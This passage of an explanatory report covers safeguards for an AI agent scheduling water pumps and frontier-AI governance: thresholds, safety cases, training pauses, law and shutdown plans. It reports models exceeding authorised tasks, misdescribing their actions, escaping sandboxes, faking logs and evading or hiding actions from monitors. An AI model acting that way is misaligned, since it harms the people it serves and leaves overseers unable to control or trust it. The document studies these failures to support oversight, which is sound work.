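The float switch at 4.8 metres stays in place in case the decision module fails. Fuel depots follow the same principle. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield depot in England, investigators recommended a high-integrity system to prevent overfilling, according to *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. A draft British standard for petrol tanks, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Safety Integrity for Overfill Prevention Systems for Bulk Fuel Storage Tanks* (2025), specifies an automatic system of at least safety integrity level (SIL) 1 that is physically and electrically separate from the tank's level gauge.

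Water is much less dangerous than petrol, but the decision module should also have its own level sensor, because a safeguard that relies on the agent's sensor can make the same mistakes. Installing and testing two extra sensors would cost far less than a flooded road.

### Running without the agent

In the original design, an operator who disconnected the agent might have left both pumps running with nothing to stop them. Now the operator turns a switch that makes the plant ignore new schedules and discard the current one, and the baseline controller takes over. This doesn't require the agent's cooperation, and the agent has no account or program inside the plant that could remain after it is disconnected.

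CISA advises operators to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation. The station could switch back if the tank level differs from the forecast by more than 0.3 metres or the plant rejects three schedules in a row. The agent might also stop working. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* describes attacks that use up an organisation's AI allowance and lock out its staff, and reports that the agencies want infrastructure operators to keep manual fallbacks ready.

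Many organisations may not be able to operate manually for long. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15 percent of respondents said their organisation could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). These are the respondents' own estimates, and a drill might show that some are too optimistic.

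If four teams of two each practised running a station by hand for four hours every three months, they would spend 128 working hours a year. At $50 an hour, that would cost $6,400, more than the agent's advantage over the timer at one station. A utility should practise manual operation even if it has only conventional controls, so not all of this cost is due to the agent.

### The redesigned station

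At the engineer's station, the agent now plans the pumping but doesn't operate the pumps. The table's last column shows whether each measure works about equally well against an honest mistake by the agent, an attacker who has taken it over, and an agent that disobeys its instructions.

| Decision | First plan | Redesign | Equally effective against all three? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Keep costs low | Keep costs low within stated level limits | No; they mainly prevent mistakes |
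| Data | Permanent two-way link and internet access | One-way export; prices arrive in a file | Yes |
| Commands | Start, stop, open, close, set schedule | One schedule a day, checked by a separate program | Yes |
| Approval | None | Operator reviews the schedule on an independent graph | No; a plausible bad schedule may pass |
| Takeover | None | Baseline controller at 4.4 metres, with its own sensor | Yes |
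| Interlock | None | Separate float switch at 4.8 metres | Yes |
| Maintenance | Agent not informed | Padlock on the pump's power switch | Yes |
| Fallback | Operator, if available | Baseline controller, then trained operators | Yes |

Most of the measures that work equally well against honest mistakes, attackers and disobedient agents act on the equipment or on the agent's access to it. A float switch, for example, responds to the height of the water, whatever the reason for the command that raised it. Instructions depend on the agent's judgement and approval depends on the operator's, which an attacker or a disobedient agent can exploit. The engineer should still use both instructions and approval, because honest mistakes may well be the most common of the three problems.

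An attacker who enters the plant's network by another route might reprogram the baseline controller or the program that checks the schedule, and the utility needs ordinary network security to stop him. The float switch and the padlock would still work, as long as nobody has connected them to the network for convenience.

The agent can still do some harm by buying electricity at the wrong time, or by keeping the tank near the bottom of its permitted range on the night of a large fire. The utility can reduce the second danger by raising the minimum level, but this requires more storage and gives up some of the savings. The agent's remaining work is much closer to the low-risk work that ASD's ACSC recommends for agents. It is also closer to what a timer can do, so the engineer should check again whether the agent is worth its price.

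## Deciding when to release, restrict or halt a system

The utility still has to decide when to let the redesigned agent's schedules run real pumps, and what would make it withdraw that authority. Companies that train AI models face a similar decision before each release, with far more at stake. Either decision is easier to make well if someone writes down beforehand what evidence would justify going ahead and what would mean stopping, because once a system is saving money, people find reasons to keep it running.

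### Four stages at the pumping station

A plant can widen an agent's authority in four stages. The numbers in the table are illustrative and assume a station where the agent writes one schedule a day.

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to move on | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Writes schedules for a simulated station | 3,000 varied nights in a row without an unsafe schedule | An unsafe schedule restarts the count |
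| Advice only | Writes a daily schedule for the real station, while a timer runs the pumps | A year without an unsafe schedule, and savings that would have beaten the timer's | An unsafe schedule |
| Limited action | Its schedule runs one pump on weekdays, with staff on site | Three months without causing the baseline controller to take over, and a successful disconnection drill | A takeover it caused, or a report that doesn't match the plant's records |
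| Wider action | Its schedule runs both pumps at all hours, then at other stations a few at a time | Checks continue | The same readings, or a new version of the model |

Simulation is the easiest way to run many trials, and by the 3/p rule, 3,000 simulated nights without an unsafe schedule support a claim that fewer than one schedule in 1,000 is unsafe. But the simulator may leave out something about the real town, which the engineer has a chance to find during the year of advice. Even a full year without an unsafe schedule is compatible with an underlying rate of about three a year, so the baseline controller and the float switch have to be working before the third stage, however good the agent's record.

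Restricting the agent should be easier than giving it more control. Any shift operator should be able to return it to giving only advice without a meeting, while giving it more control should require a review by someone whose budget doesn't benefit from the savings. An unnecessary restriction costs little. If the agent saves $5,000 a year more than the timer, a month of advice alone costs about $400 in lost savings.

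A new version of the model should be tested in simulation again, then perhaps run for a month in an advisory role. If the contract allows it, the utility can try the new version at one station and keep the old one at the other 29, so that a new fault can't affect all 30 at once.

### Capability thresholds

Model developers also work in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes research in isolated environments, then use by the company's own staff, then release to customers, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it now thinks its most advanced models can be trained responsibly only without live internet access. As a model gains wider access, the company relies more on the model behaving well. A developer has no equivalent inside its customers' systems to the float switch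 that the pumping station keeps at every stage.

Developers decide how much protection a model needs partly by setting capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards before it continues. The early policies that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares also set conditions for halting development and deployment if the safeguards are insufficient. Developers base thresholds on capability partly because it is easier to test than propensity, which is what a model tends to do.

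According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches Critical, the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general aim.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold, and it tightened its monitoring without waiting for proof. Further tests showed that Astra had crossed it. In one, the model broke out of a hardened web browser's isolation and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra was Critical, and began releasing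 it two days later.

OpenAI therefore still released Astra after it crossed the threshold, but with more restrictions. OpenAI's test was whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI itself judged that they did. It initially limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and trained the model to refuse more requests. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 still got past the model's own refusals, so OpenAI had to rely on its other filters to stop those.

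One of the safeguards, automatic monitoring of the model's actions and written reasoning, became weaker with Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers told it to. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, which the overview counts as an improvement. But a model could receive fewer flags either because it behaved better or because it was harder to monitor, and the count alone can't show which. Astra also did much worse than Sol in AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks, which is another reason not to rely on the flag count.

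The monitoring also affects customers. If the monitor flags an action by an agent that uses Astra through OpenAI's API, the task stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes happen to legitimate work, including long-running tasks. An agent that runs pumps using Astra could stop working one night even though its actions were legitimate.

### Safety cases

A threshold shows how dangerous a model could be. In a safety case, developers have to explain why that danger is acceptable in a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers became interested in them.

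At the station, the main claim might be that the tank will overflow less than once in 500 years. It rests on three smaller claims: the agent writes a dangerous schedule no more than twice a year, the safeguards fail no more than once in 1,000 times, and nothing that misleads the agent also disables the safeguards. The evidence would be the simulation results, the test records for the float switch, and a wiring diagram that shows separate sensors. A reviewer who doubts the conclusion can look for the weakest claim, which is probably the third.

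On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because a model's behaviour becomes more complex with each new level of capability, and the rigour of aviation or nuclear power becomes harder to match. By November, the company was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

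A safety case can also be a formality. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard, although engineers had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had left many hazards unresolved. An AI developer that has already announced a release date could easily write its safety case the same way. The remedy is a reviewer who has no stake in the release and can refuse it.

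### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, two developers accepted delays to training after their models caused security breaches. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after finding breaches by its models.

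OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that before the restart, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, but the company did not announce this until 23 October. Attacking the repaired system before restarting is much better than restarting hastily, as OpenAI did in July.

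Outsiders could confirm only part of this. During a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

These pauses show that a large developer can stop training and start again within weeks. They are weaker evidence that thresholds work, because both of OpenAI's pauses followed security failures, and a threshold should make a company act before a failure occurs.

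The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October, is better evidence because it followed internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes described its actions inaccurately and went beyond its authorised task without checking with the user. But it also wrote better than its predecessor and gave up less easily, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between a model that stays within bounds and one that keeps working when a task gets hard.

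OpenAI withheld the model for reasons that matter to a water works, where an agent that exceeds its task and misreports what it did would be a poor choice. But politicians and journalists were watching the company closely when it made the decision, and it might have decided differently under less scrutiny. OpenAI also hopes to build later models on the same base, so a customer should ask what changed before trusting them.

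Anthropic announced the most recent delay on 30 November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will start initial training of its next model in January instead of November, or later if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Dario Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted this. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work.

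METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, the six-week delay gives up as much progress as a three-month delay would have a year before. Whether the delay makes the next model safer depends on how the company uses the time.

### Promises that a company can change

All these decisions were voluntary. OpenAI has committed to slowing or stopping work on "systems we find ourselves unable to sufficiently safeguard". But OpenAI decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient, and it would lose money by stopping.

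A developer can also change its commitments. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it adopted a policy under which it would not necessarily pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Critics saw this as proof that developers keep voluntary commitments only until doing so becomes expensive. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace, and those that had stopped could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

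Anthropic's argument is coherent, but every developer can make it, and if they all do, nobody pauses. Anthropic still delayed its next model later that year, after dropping the pledge. The weaker promise did not prevent a cautious decision, but it gave customers less reason to expect another.

The companies now say they want rules for everyone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the September pause had "a real competitive cost" and that OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. It proposes shared thresholds based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor the model. Perplexity is easy to compare if everyone uses the same text, but it measures danger only indirectly. Two models that predict text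 equally well could differ greatly in how often they exceed their authority.

Amodei wants legislation that would block the training or release of models above certain thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. He also wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties. But he considers stopping AI development entirely to be infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

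### What the law requires

Existing laws divide the duties between the companies that build AI and those that use it. The European Union's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Lawmakers have postponed the duties for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

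Article 14 of the Act will then require the system's provider, here the integrator, to design it so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The plant's operator must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the operator has reason to think the system presents a risk, the operator must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

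Whether the pumping agent is covered may depend on its design. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The agent in the engineer's first plan could burst a pipe, so it probably met the second part of the definition. The redesigned agent may not meet it, because separate devices prevent its mistakes from causing accidents. The engineer should get legal advice, but Article 14 is a sensible checklist either way.

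California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most advanced models and places no duties on a utility that uses one. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They can loosen the framework, but they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the requirements of SB 53 and the EU Act, and applies to some internal uses of models as well as released products.

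SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, which helps explain why OpenAI had no duty to report the Hugging Face breach. An agent that emptied a town's water tank without hurting anyone might also fall outside this part of the law.

Illinois has added an audit requirement that California's law lacks. An auditor can check whether a developer did what it promised in its framework, which a customer can't tell from reading the framework. But an audit of the developer won't reveal that a utility has connected its interlock to the wrong sensor.

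### Warning levels

None of these laws specifies when a shift operator should disconnect an agent. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, found that governments similarly lack a clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that developers set out who must alert whom, and practise the procedure regularly.

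In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes a scale of warnings based on seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed anywhere |
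| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern across different uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

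Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, and the events of that summer show how hard it would be to choose one. The Hugging Face breach began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but it also involved unauthorised access, faked log entries and harm to another company, which are closer to level 4. The scale combines where an incident happened with how serious it was, and these can suggest different levels. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also note that by level 4 the systems may already be in wide use.

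A utility can use the scale to act on warnings from other organisations. If they report a consistent pattern of incidents with the model it uses (level 3), the utility can go back to using its agent only for advice, before anything goes wrong at its own stations.

### Stopping before the cause is known

OpenAI now has a rule for its own tests that addresses part of the gap RAND identified. When its monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, staff had investigated an alert and let the test continue. The new rule puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to continue. The monitoring alone adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

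Thirty minutes would be too long at the pumping station, but the engineer can apply the same principle with a shorter time. An operator who sees something odd should disconnect the agent before investigating.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidental loss of control, such as several systems interacting too fast for anyone to supervise, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI works against attempts to stop it. For accidents, it recommends circuit-breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly, like those that halt share trading. For adversarial cases, it recommends planned escalation, from closer monitoring to shutting down networks or, in the worst case, power supplies.

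The framework concerns global catastrophes, and nobody has tested it in one. An operator on a night shift also can't be expected to know which of the two kinds of incident she is facing, but if the first action is the same for both, she can take it without knowing.

Gruetzemacher's advice about what comes next is more useful to a plant. He separates containment, which stops the incident, from neutralisation, which removes the threat, and warns against relaxing containment before neutralisation is complete. If a water utility disconnects an agent but leaves its credentials valid, reconnecting it may restart the problem. His most drastic measures also matter to a utility that has no AI, because a government that cut power or networks to contain someone else's system would cut them for the utility too.

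### A shutdown plan for the station

The engineer can fit the plan on one page and post it in the control room.

| Signal | Who acts | Action | What runs next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tank reaches 4.4 metres, or the plant rejects three schedules in a row | Nobody; the switch is automatic | The plant discards the agent's schedule | Baseline controller |
| The pumps do something the schedule doesn't explain, or the agent's report doesn't match the plant's records | Operator on shift, without asking anyone | Turns the switch that makes the plant ignore the agent | Baseline controller |
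| The developer replaces the model or stops the task, or other users report a pattern of incidents | Engineer on call | Returns the agent to simulation or advice | Timer, with the baseline controller as backup |
| Someone finds an account, program or connection that nobody approved | Operator disconnects the agent; security manager cuts the plant's outside links and revokes credentials | Staff keep the logs and check the controllers for changes | Baseline controller, or trained operators by hand if someone may have altered it |

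The page should give names, deputies and telephone numbers, including the hospital's. It should also state that nobody will face discipline for disconnecting the agent in good faith. If operators expect to have to justify a false alarm to the manager who bought the agent, they will wait for more evidence, and the tank may not leave time for that.

Reconnecting the agent should require signatures from both the operations manager and the engineer. Before signing, they should know why the agent was disconnected, confirm that its old credentials no longer work, and check that it left no program or schedule behind. The agent then restarts at the advice stage. If they can't find the cause, the agent stays off and the station keeps using the timer, which loses about $14 a day in savings.

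The utility should test the plan before any pump runs on the agent's schedule, and every few months after that. It should hold at least one drill at night without warning, with the internet unplugged and the engineer's phone switched off.
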